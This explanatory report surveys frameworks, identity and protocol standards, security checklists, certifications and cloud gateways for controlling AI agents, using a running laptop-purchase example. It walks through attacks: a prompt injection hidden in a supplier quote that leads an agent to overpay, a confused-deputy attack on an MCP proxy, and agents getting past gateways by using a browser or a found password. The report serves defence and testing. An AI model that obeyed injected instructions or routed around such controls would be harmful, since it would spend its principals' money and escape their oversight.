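The framework also describes an agent system at Bank of Singapore, a private bank, that reads clients' tax and company records and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. People make the final decisions, so the system cannot accept a client by itself, but an error in the memo could still mislead a reviewer.

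In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions that cover AI agents. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk. Banks therefore have a stronger reason to follow them than ordinary companies have to follow IMDA's framework.

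### Australia and agents from different companies

Most of these texts assume that one organisation can control the agent or at least stop using it. This assumption does not hold when agents from different companies interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, examines this problem. The Australian AI Safety Institute released it on 10 August as its first publication, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The report imposes no duties, makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any action.

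Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. The table applies their three tiers to the laptop order.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | The procurement agent asks the company's own price-comparison agent for help, and the company can stop both |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | The agent buys through a shared marketplace, and the company relies on the marketplace to deal with a misbehaving seller's agent |
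| Open environments | No central authority | The agent negotiates with an unknown seller's agent on the internet, and the company can restrict only its own side |

*Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), an earlier study for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, identified six ways groups of agents can fail inside a single environment. The 2026 work also covers who can act on each risk. In the second and third tiers, this is often someone other than the company that deployed the agent.

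IMDA warns, for example, that agents at competing firms could observe one another's prices and converge on higher ones, even if nobody told them to collude. A gate at each firm that checks every price change against that firm's rules might find nothing wrong. A single seller usually lacks the information to detect the pattern, but a marketplace operator could compare prices across sellers, and a competition authority could investigate.

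One option Reid and colleagues consider for agents on the open internet is to restrict their operating scope. The company could let its procurement agent deal only with suppliers the company has already vetted. It might miss a cheaper laptop, but it would know whom to contact if an order went wrong.

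## How do identity and protocol standards limit what an agent may do?

Advice like Singapore's framework limits an agent only if the company running the agent follows it. Identity standards can limit an agent through the services it calls. When an agent asks an ordering system to buy laptops, the system can check the agent's credentials and refuse the request if they are missing, expired or meant for another service. This check happens outside the agent, so an instruction hidden in a supplier's quote cannot switch it off.

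The standards use capitalised words to label their rules: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation, and MAY or OPTIONAL for a free choice. Compliance is voluntary, so a company that ignores a MUST breaks no law, but other companies' services may reject its agent's requests.

### One delegated request, step by step

Most agent protocols build on OAuth, a set of rules that lets a person give a program access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives an *access token*, a short piece of signed data, and presents it with each request. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, follows an invoice agent through such a system. The laptop order would work in much the same way if the procurement agent asked a second agent to compare quotes:

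1. The employee signs in and authorises the procurement agent to read quotes and place orders.
2. The company's *authorisation server*, which issues tokens, gives the agent a token that lasts ten minutes and works only with the quote database and the ordering system.
3. The procurement agent presents this token to the authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the comparison agent. A finished internet standard, RFC 8693, defines this exchange.
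4. The new token lasts two minutes, works only with the quote database and allows only reading. It names the employee, the comparison agent and the procurement agent that delegated the work.
5. The quote database checks the signature, the expiry time, the permissions and the chain of names, then returns the quotes.
6. If the comparison agent presents the same token to the ordering system, that system refuses it.

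The table lists the main fields in such a token. Several also appear in an example token in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents.

| Field | What the service learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | Which server issued the token, and that nobody has altered it | Whether that server deserves trust |
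| `sub` | The person for whom the agent is acting | Whether that person wanted this action |
| `act` | The agent making the request, and any agents before it | Whose instructions the agent is following |
| `scope` | Broad permissions, such as reading quotes | Whether using them now is sensible |
| `authorization_details` | Specific permitted operations | Whether several permitted operations add up to a harmful one |
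| `aud` | The service the token is for | What that service will do with the data |
| `exp` | When the token expires | Whether someone has withdrawn permission since |
| `cnf` | The cryptographic key the sender must hold | Whether an attacker controls the program that holds it |

A request can be bad even when every field in it is correct. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in its quote for the procurement agent to buy at double the usual price. When the agent obeys, its order still correctly identifies the agent and the employee it acts for, and includes a valid token that allows orders.

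A narrow token still limits the damage. If only the comparison agent reads the hidden line, it cannot place the order itself. But it could recommend the dishonest supplier to the procurement agent, which does have permission to buy.

The service therefore also needs rules about the content of a request. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample rule lets its invoice agent make a payment only if the agent is working for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The rule would block a payment to an attacker's new account, but not a small overpayment to an approved supplier. The Coalition wants such checks at every step of a chain and at the final tool, because a check only at the first gateway would miss what later agents do.

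### Identity, decisions and revocation

A token can identify an agent only if the agent has its own identity. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), by a group at the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, calls sharing human credentials with agents the most pressing security threat. The group's members report AI agents deciding insurance claims while logged in as human adjusters. NIST also warns against this practice in its posts on identity.

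SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives programs identities without stored passwords. South's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the OpenID Foundation published in October 2025, explains how an agent could use it. Software called SPIRE verifies where the agent is running and issues it a short-lived cryptographic document, which SPIRE replaces automatically. The agent and a service can then verify each other's identity.

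SPIFFE identifies a program but does not predict its behaviour. Someone could also replace the AI model inside an agent without changing the agent's credentials. For agents that need higher assurance, the Coalition for Secure AI wants the identity tied to a signed record of the exact code and version, and a runtime check that the agent matches it. This would detect a swapped model, though an approved model can still follow a hidden instruction.

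The service also has to decide whether a known agent may take a particular action. When South was writing, the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group was developing a standard way for enforcement points to request this decision from a decision point. An ordering system could check whether the procurement agent may place an €18,000 order for a certain employee, and the decision point would permit or deny it. A common format makes it easier to apply one policy across many products, but it does not supply the policy. The decision may still be wrong if the enforcement point leaves out the amount, the kind of gap Shaw found in tests of Oathpost.

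A permission can also become outdated while a task is running. Suppose an administrator suspends the procurement agent at 10:02, but its token is valid until 10:10. An ordering system that checks only the token will keep accepting the agent's orders until then. The *Shared Signals Framework*, another OpenID Foundation standard, lets the identity system send the ordering system a security event almost immediately, but the ordering system must be set up to receive and act on such events.

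Short token lifetimes help when a signal fails to arrive. The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes, but its members have found companies storing tokens that last four months. Even a few minutes may be too long for a fast agent. South gives the example of an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes in seconds, and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. A token that allowed only one order would make the eight-minute gap far less dangerous.

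### What do MCP and Agent2Agent require?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has by far the widest reach of the standards here with available figures. Its current version came out on 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give work to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, and the first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

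| Question | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Does a server have to control access? | Yes, but MCP's own OAuth rules are optional | Yes, for every operation, under rules the operator chooses |
| What if the agent lacks permission? | Under the OAuth rules, the server SHOULD refuse and list the missing permissions | The agent can pause the task and ask for authorisation |
| Does a person have to approve actions? | A person SHOULD be able to deny tool calls | Left to the operator |
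| What does an approval cover? | The permissions each service defines | Not defined |

#### MCP: strict about tokens, flexible about approval

MCP originally had no authentication. Its maintainers added an OAuth framework in March 2025. In June 2025, they required clients, the software that connects agents to servers, to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server could not collect tokens for other services. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, confirms that authorisation is still optional in the July 2026 version. Servers reached over the web SHOULD follow the OAuth rules, but servers that run as local programs on the user's machine SHOULD NOT, and instead take credentials from their environment.

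A server that adopts the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules must reject any token issued for another service and must not pass the client's token on. If the server forwarded the procurement agent's token to an accounting system, the accounting system's logs could attribute the request to the wrong program. The developer largely decides how the server logs in to the accounting system. South found that companies often built their own solutions for this step, where many real actions take effect.

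If an agent's token does not cover an action, the server SHOULD refuse and list the permissions the action requires. The client can then request a new token, usually by involving the user. Under the autumn 2026 working draft, clients are to request the new permissions together with all those they requested before. This avoids repeated prompts, but an agent that needed permission to place orders for one purchase may keep it for the rest of a long task. The principle of least privilege would suggest dropping it after the purchase.

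Requirements for consent to individual actions are weaker. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) set out the principle that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations. However, the protocol's current *Tools* (2026) only recommends that a person be able to deny calls and that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive ones. An MCP server that receives an €18,000 order has no standard way to verify that anyone saw a confirmation prompt. A company that wants a reliable approval check has to build it into the client it controls or the ordering system.

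MCP is much firmer about consent to a *connection*. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on a proxy server, which connects many clients to an outside service under a single fixed identity:

1. A user approves the proxy, and the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link.
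3. The user clicks the link. The outside service recognises the cookie and skips its consent screen.
4. The login code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and gains the user's access.

The proxy is a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. To prevent the attack, it MUST record which clients each user has approved and show a consent page that names the client and the permissions requested. These measures protect the user from an unknown client, but they don't prevent a bad purchase by a client the user has approved.

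#### A2A: a standard way to ask, but not to answer

In A2A, each agent publishes an *agent card* that describes its skills and how to contact it. A signature can confirm who published the card, but the A2A specification makes both signatures and the fields for security requirements optional. Even a verified signature does not show that the publisher is trustworthy, so the company in the laptop example would still have to decide whether to deal with that seller.

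A2A's most useful feature for runtime control is that an agent can pause a task while it waits for authorisation. If a seller's agent needs authorisation to reserve twenty laptops, it can mark the task as waiting. The procurement agent can then pause its own task and pass the request back until it reaches a person or system that can decide. As AGNTCY explains, A2A deliberately does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents must not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

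A2A requests are also hard to check automatically. An MCP call contains the name of a tool, so a gateway can block "place order" and allow "read quotes". An A2A request contains free text that the receiving agent interprets, so a gateway between the two agents has no tool name to compare with its rules.

AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the sender's permissions, since a dishonest agent could otherwise claim permissions it did not have. The receiving agent would also have to compare the declaration with the work it performs. No such extension exists yet, and neither does a standard token tied to a single A2A task. Companies that need these limits now can agree on their own format, but each new partner would have to support it.

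### Which IETF drafts would fill the gaps?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the standards behind these protocols. Finished standards already include token exchange and the `authorization_details` field. The table lists work that was still in draft or under discussion when AGNTCY (August 2026) or South (October 2025) described it. The status of the older entries may have changed since.

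| Draft or proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Let a client identify itself with a web address it controls, without registering at each service | Draft, August 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry a fixed record of a chain of calls within one organisation | Draft, August 2026 |
| Cross-Domain AuthZ Information Sharing for Agents | Pass authorisation details between organisations | Draft, August 2026 |
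| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | Exchange one organisation's token for another's without losing the user's identity | In development, October 2025 |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | Use a company's login system to obtain a token for an outside service | Draft, October 2025 |
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | Issue tokens that name both the user and the agent | Proposal, October 2025 |
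| Web Bot Auth | Let agents sign web requests so that websites can identify the platform behind them | Proposal, October 2025 |

MCP already recommends Client ID Metadata Documents, although the specification is still a draft, and is phasing out an older method that let any client register itself automatically. South criticises the older method because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. The new method at least lets a service identify who controls the client's web address.

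Most of the unfinished standards work concerns agents that cross organisational boundaries. A company can already issue and exchange narrow tokens among its own agents, so missing standards don't justify giving an internal agent a four-month token.

### Payments with signed limits

A normal payment permission may tell a service only that the agent can pay. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) adds a signed record of what the user wants to buy, called a *mandate*. South describes two:

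- An *Intent Mandate* records the user's instruction, such as buying twenty laptops for no more than €18,000 by the end of the month.
- A *Cart Mandate* records a specific purchase, including the seller and the price.

Normally the user reviews the purchase and signs the Cart Mandate. For a task the user has authorised in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate exactly. If the cheapest suitable offer costs €18,500, the agent has to go back to the employee. A payment service that compares the mandates can refuse the order if the agent tries to pay anyway.

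A limit in a signed record is a stronger control than an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the agent cannot change it without invalidating the signature. The record also gives the buyer and the seller evidence in a dispute. A seller can show that the employee approved a particular cart, and the employee can show that the agent exceeded the instruction.

The control is only as precise as the instruction, so a program has little to check if the employee asks for "good laptops at a fair price". A hidden line in a quote could steer the agent towards a worse laptop that still meets every condition. Two €18,000 orders could each match the same Intent Mandate, so the payment service must track which mandates an agent has already used.

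Bank transfers and securities trades also need protection for the underlying connection. FAPI, an OpenID Foundation security profile for high-risk services, ties each token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies a token cannot use it without the key. A bank can apply FAPI to agents without waiting for a new standard, although it was not designed for them.

### Chains, consent and trust between organisations

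**Chains of delegation** can hide who asked for an action. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person through several agents until the final service can identify only "Agent D" as the requester. Nested names in a token would solve this if every agent and service preserved them, but many do not.

Narrowing an agent's token also involves a trade-off between speed and revocation. If agents obtain each narrower token from a central server, the server can stop issuing them when the user withdraws permission, but every exchange takes time. Formats such as Biscuits and Macaroons let an agent narrow a token without contacting the issuer, but South warns that there is then no clear way to cancel all the copies immediately. The delay of a central exchange seems worth accepting for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

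The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that companies limit the length of delegation chains and, when they cancel one delegation, cancel all those below it. A company can enforce this for agents it controls, but with an outside agent it can restrict only the permissions and lifetime of the tokens it hands over. Narrower tokens do not stop two agents from combining permissions that each needs for its work, so the company still needs rules that apply to the data wherever it goes.

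**Consent fatigue**, in which people approve requests without reading them, gets worse as agents get faster. NIST's posts also describe this problem. In South's advertising example, asking an analyst to approve hundreds of budget changes would be pointless. It would be better to set a total budget and a list of permitted campaigns in advance, then ask the analyst only about exceptions. An existing OpenID standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, can send those requests to the analyst's phone while the agent continues with other work.

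South also proposes that users approve a goal in ordinary language and that AI translate it into exact permissions. This is convenient, but the user may never examine the permissions that the software enforces. "Book my travel for the conference" could reasonably include a hotel, but it is less clear that it includes a non-refundable business-class ticket. The software should at least show the user the spending limit and any irreversible actions before it starts.

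The Model Context Protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which the protocol's blog lists as stable, lets a company's administrators decide centrally which servers employees' agents can use. Employees no longer have to approve each connection, but a mistake by one administrator may affect everyone.

**Trust between organisations** is the hardest of these problems because no single administrator can solve it. SPIFFE works well where a company controls the machines, but a supplier cannot inspect the machine running a customer's agent. The OpenID Foundation recommends its own OpenID Federation, in which organisations publish signed information about their keys and services, and authorities trusted by both sides vouch for it. The foundation acknowledges that the system does not address prompt injection or replace checks on individual actions.

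For unknown agents, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends short-lived credentials and cautious defaults such as read-only access. Read-only access lets an agent browse a supplier's public catalogue but not place an order. A supplier that wants to sell laptops to unknown agents therefore has to allow more than that, and it needs some way to establish who will pay.

Some agents avoid these checks by operating a website through a browser, as a person would. South notes that such an agent bypasses controls on programmatic access and that a website can rarely distinguish its clicks from the user's. Web Bot Auth could identify the platform behind the agent, but it would not show whether the employee had authorised the order.

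## What controls have industry security groups written, and can anyone certify them?

A supplier can use a valid token to identify which agent sent an order, but not to check whether the company behind the agent has working controls on it. Security groups and vendors have published lists of ways agents fail and catalogues of controls, and since 2025 they have also offered certificates for agents.

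A list of risks helps a company decide what to worry about, but a tester needs specific controls to pass or fail an agent. For example, if the risk is that an agent may misuse its purchasing tool, a control could be that the software blocks any purchase above €5,000 until a manager approves it. A tester can check this control by having the agent try to order €18,000 worth of laptops.

### From a risk to a measure

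OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an open community that writes free guidance on software security. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, lists ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) linked several of them to real incidents, including one in which Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, used legitimate tools destructively.

According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, *tool misuse* (ASI02) means that an agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input. *Identity and privilege abuse* (ASI03) means that an agent unintentionally reuses, escalates or leaks access it has inherited. The table lists an example of each risk and the measures against it. The first example comes from Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, and the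 second example and the measures come from Aikido, another security vendor. The last row adds a possible test.

| | Tool misuse | Identity and privilege abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Someone tricks an invoice agent into emailing confidential documents to an outsider | An agent keeps a login key in its memory after the task that needed it |
| Measures | Narrow tool permissions, a sandbox, checks on inputs and a policy check on every call | Short-lived credentials, permissions for one task, separate agent identities and authorisation of every action |
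| Possible test | Hide the instruction in an invoice and see whether the email leaves | Finish the task, then try to use the key for another one |

The measures are not interchangeable. If the invoice agent needs to send email, removing the email tool is not an option, and checking the recipient would be more useful. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) describes turning the list into controls, detection signals and checkpoints as the practical challenge for companies.

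Vendors sometimes treat the list as if it were already a standard. Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE* matches features of its agent toolkit to the ten risks, and Palo Alto Networks says its products mitigate all ten. This helps customers find relevant features, but "compliance" is too strong a word because the list doesn't define how much protection a product needs to pass.

### What could a tester check on a running agent?

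OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) sets three levels of requirements. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one chapter on agents and one on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OWASP says that the standard is not a governance framework and that every requirement should be testable.

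The table lists five requirements from a draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, with a suggested way to test each one on the procurement agent.

| Draft requirement | Level | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks privileged or irreversible actions until it has verified a person's approval | 1 | Withhold approval for the €18,000 order and check that nothing reaches the ordering system |
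| Software enforces limits on time, spending and nested tasks | 1 | Give the agent a search that can never succeed and see when it stops |
| An approval covers only the exact action shown and works once | 2 | Approve twenty laptops, then submit an order for thirty with the same approval |
| Software checks authorisation again on every call | 2 | Withdraw the agent's permission between two calls |
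| The operator can halt a group of agents within a set time and prevent new ones from starting | 3 | Trigger the stop while several agents are working, and time it |

All five tests check what the software does while agents are running, so a company could not pass them with a policy document. The third test addresses the forged approvals that Errico warns about.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets every requirement. For example, the draft requires that the AI model never make access decisions itself. A tester can make the model output that a user is allowed to open a file, and check that the software still blocks access. But there could be another route to the file, so someone also has to read the code and settings.

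The draft is too lenient about shutdowns. A company with fifty agents could reach Level 2, the recommended minimum, without any way to stop them all at once. It would need that ability most if its other controls failed.

The final standard is much shorter than its drafts. In the programme for a June conference, OWASP (2026) still advertised more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. The final version keeps the main ideas. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists spending limits, human approval, runtime authorisation and kill switches among the subjects of its agent chapter. Some of the wording is different. One draft requirement covered both regularly replacing an agent's credentials and quickly withdrawing them after a suspected compromise, while requirement C9.4.3 in version 1.0 covers only replacing them on a defined schedule.

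Some of these requirements are stricter than the protocols they apply to. MCP's OAuth rules are optional, but Beard reports that the AISVS chapter on MCP includes checking access tokens on every request and screening tool responses for hidden instructions. The draft agent chapter also has a Level 2 requirement to enforce the user's delegated permissions at every later call, much as the Coalition for Secure AI's identity paper recommends. For developers building such controls, OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* covers runtime protection and testing for single agents and groups of agents.

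### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit with a long-standing catalogue of controls for cloud services, has extended that catalogue to AI in its *AI Controls Matrix*. Version 1.1, released in mid-2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). That is only four more objectives than before. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the accompanying assessment and audit materials are at least as important as the new controls.

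Much of the matrix covers the company and its infrastructure, including physical security, staff and business continuity, which a tester cannot check by giving an agent a task. Among the AI-specific controls Bregkou names, the one on prompt injection is the easiest to test on a running agent, because a tester can hide an instruction in a supplier's quote. Another covers testing the response to AI incidents, which calls for a drill, and a third is a list of the components in a service, for which the evidence is a document.

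The Alliance's work on agents is newer. It acquired two agent specifications in April 2026, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026). One is Errico's Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), which should be easier to test than a general control objective because its rules are specific. For instance, a tester can switch off the decision point and check that the next tool call fails.

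The Cloud Security Alliance also announced a matrix annex on catastrophic risks, such as the loss of human oversight. The annex is meant to focus on what people can test in production, and the Alliance is introducing it in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027.

### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) has a publisher, a public text and some sample implementations, but is still at an early version. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. Fogel works for Pillar Security, a founding contributor, and 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* names Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity as a co-creator. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that the project had joined its generative AI work.

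OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* sets a common format for the hooks that many agent products already offer. Before an agent acts, the software running it sends the tool, the inputs, the agent's identity and earlier steps to a separate program called a *guardian agent*. The guardian returns one of five decisions, which are much the same as those in AARM. The stated aim is for controls to work across agent frameworks, so that a company would not have to rebuild its spending limit for every vendor's agent.

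The standard defines how the two programs communicate but leaves the rules to the company, so an agent could fully support ACS even if its guardian approved every order.

The first sample implementations had serious faults. In June 2026 a contributor submitted software connecting ACS to three products: the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, and NVIDIA's toolkit for building agents. The discussion under bar-capsule (2026), in *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*, shows what happened next:

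1. The contributor reported that all 40 automated tests passed.
2. A reviewer found that the software sent messages in a format the published standard does not allow. The tests had missed this because the sample guardian expected the same wrong format.
3. The reviewer also found that the Claude Code and Cursor versions let an action proceed if the guardian returned a decision they did not recognise.
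4. The contributor corrected both faults and added tests against the published format. In a later check with the real Claude Code, the guardian's refusal stopped a command from running.

The contribution was still marked as a draft in mid-June, so companies should treat this code as an example to learn from. If the guardian gives no decision, ACS by default lets the action proceed and records that it did so, whereas AARM forbids letting it proceed. Companies can set ACS to refuse the action instead, and should do so for agents that make payments.

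Microsoft publishes a different specification with the same initials, the *Agent Control Specification*, as part of its toolkit, so a claim that a product supports "ACS" may refer to either one.

### What do certificates test?

Two newer programmes offer buyers more specific evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only the management system.

| Scheme | Who assesses | Main evidence |
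|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company itself | Answers to a questionnaire |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | An outside auditor | An audit |
| AIUC-1 | An outside auditor, with technical tests by the scheme's owner | Documents, operational controls and attempted attacks |

At Level 1 of STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's programme, a company assesses itself with a 320-question form based on the matrix and submits the result to a public registry. The company could report that it protects its agent against prompt injection even if nobody has tested the agent with a malicious message. Level 2 adds an outside audit, which makes a false answer riskier. A buyer would still need to read the audit report to learn whether the auditor read a policy, inspected a setting or tried to break a rule.

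AIUC-1, which is specifically for agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's service listing, lists 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Auditors review a company's controls once a year, and technical tests take place at least quarterly. The testing tool page *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* lists restricting unsafe tool calls as one requirement. A tester can check this by trying to make the agent place a forbidden order.

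Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that auditors collect the evidence and write the reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests. The audit firm Sensiba describes an engagement that starts by defining which product or agent to assess and combines a governance review with technical and adversarial testing. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, now offers the certificate too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

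Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence but sees several limits. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. A vendor could certify a support agent that only answers questions, then sell a customer a procurement agent the audit never covered. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results. But if a vendor adds a payment tool the day after a test, customers may use it for nearly three months before anyone tests it.

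BIAN, a banking industry association, has a comparable project. Version 0.9 of its *Agent Governance Protocol* describes a gate that blocks an action unless the agent has the authority to take it, policy allows it and any required approval has been given. More than 200 conformance tests check software against the specification, but they do not certify a vendor's agent. Software could pass them even if a bank's agents could reach the payment system without going through the gate.

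### Speed, and who writes the criteria

Speed is the best argument for leaving this work to industry. OWASP published its list of agent risks in December 2025 and a verification standard in 2026. NIST described two planned overlays for agents in August 2025 but had not released a draft of either by late October 2026. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, argues that organisations without standards improvise, usually poorly.

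Practitioners also have evidence that governments may lack. OWASP drew on thousands of incidents for the 2026 edition of its separate list for language model applications. Public standards also include some practitioners' work. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, wrote the implementation guide for the UK's AI security code, and the guide is now part of ETSI's standard.

Companies are helping to write the criteria for products they sell, which is a concern because they have an obvious reason to prefer requirements their products already meet. This doesn't show that the criteria are bad. Bargury's company sells agent security, and so does WitnessAI, which sponsors OWASP's project and praised ACS in the September announcement. Palo Alto Networks contributes to OWASP's lists and advertises that its products cover them. The Cloud Security Alliance is developing a scheme for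 rating the security of AI systems with Deloitte Italy and two vendors, PointGuardAI and Tumeryk, according to its *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026).

The conflict of interest is greatest at AIUC, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives them a reason to be strict about fraudulent payments, but less reason when the harm never leads to a claim, such as when an agent treats some customers worse than others without their noticing.

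Public requirements and tests that outsiders can repeat are a better safeguard than excluding vendors, who often know the most about how their agents work. The ACS samples passed every test their author had written, and no one found the faults until someone else compared the code with the published standard.

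## What do cloud and business software platforms enforce?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer controls that can block an agent's tool call before it takes effect. The customer usually has to route the agent's traffic through the control, write the rules and choose a mode that blocks calls. Makers of business software also sell registries and dashboards that can show a company which agents it has, but these need another component to block an action.

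### Amazon's gateway

Bedrock AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and operating agents. Its gateway sits between agents and their tools, and its Policy feature checks each tool call that passes through the gateway. AWS moved Policy from preview to general availability on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

AWS put the check outside the agent because it treats the model as untrusted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also points out that checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit. The gateway gives the agent a list of tools that omits any the rules would always block. A procurement agent would not see a payroll tool on its list, and if it guessed the tool's name, the gateway would still block the call.

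Policy denies everything by default, but only after a company attaches its gateway to a *policy engine*, the component that stores and applies the rules. *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway*, a checklist entry from the security vendor Trend Micro, warns that without a policy engine, agents can call any tool the gateway offers.

Like any gateway, this one checks only the traffic that goes through it. If a procurement agent can run commands and finds a password for the ordering system, it could place an order directly, without going through the gateway.

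A company must also choose one of two modes. In ENFORCE mode, the engine allows or denies each call. In LOG_ONLY mode, it flags calls without blocking them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends LOG_ONLY for testing new rules.

Someone could easily leave the engine in that mode by mistake. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a developer's test of the preview version in December 2025. A $2,000 refund went through, and the gateway's log didn't show the policy decision. AWS records that decision in separate traces, so users have to know to look there.

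AWS's descriptions of the two modes cover what happens after the engine reaches a decision, but not whether a call proceeds (failing open) or is blocked (failing closed) if the engine doesn't respond. A company that plans to let an agent make payments should test this by cutting off the engine in a trial system and checking whether the next call goes through.

### A refund rule, line by line

Policy's rules are written in Cedar, a language AWS developed. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS contributed Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in late 2025. The rule below, from AWS's *Policy Overview*, limits an agent that pays refunds.

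| Line of the rule | What it means |
|---|---|
| `permit(` | The rule allows something. A rule that blocks would start with `forbid`. |
| `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,` | The caller must have logged in through OAuth. |
| `action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",` | The rule covers one operation of one tool, processing a refund. |
| `resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"…/refund-gateway")` | It applies only to calls through this gateway (shortened here from a longer address). |
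| `when {` | The conditions follow. All of them must hold. |
| `principal.hasTag("username") &&` | The caller's token must contain a username. |
| `principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&` | That username must be `refund-agent`. |
| `context.input.amount < 500 };` | The amount in the tool call must be below 500. |

AWS traces a $450 refund through this rule:

1. The agent requests a refund of $450 on order 12345.
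2. The gateway reads the token that came with the request, which gives the caller's ID as `user-123` and the username as `refund-agent`.
3. The gateway combines the token and the tool call into one question for the policy engine: may `user-123` process a refund through this gateway, given this order number and this amount?
4. Every condition holds, so the engine answers ALLOW.

If the agent had requested a $600 refund, the last condition would have failed. With no other rule allowing the refund, the engine would have returned DENY.

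The username comes from the token, so the model cannot alter it. But the model supplies the refund amount, and it may have misread the order or followed a hidden instruction. The rule keeps refunds below $500 but cannot check whether $450 is the right amount.

The policy engine also receives the order number, but the rule does not use it. The agent could therefore refund the wrong order or the same order twice. The three refunds discussed earlier would all pass, because each is below $500 and a Cedar rule does not take earlier requests into account.

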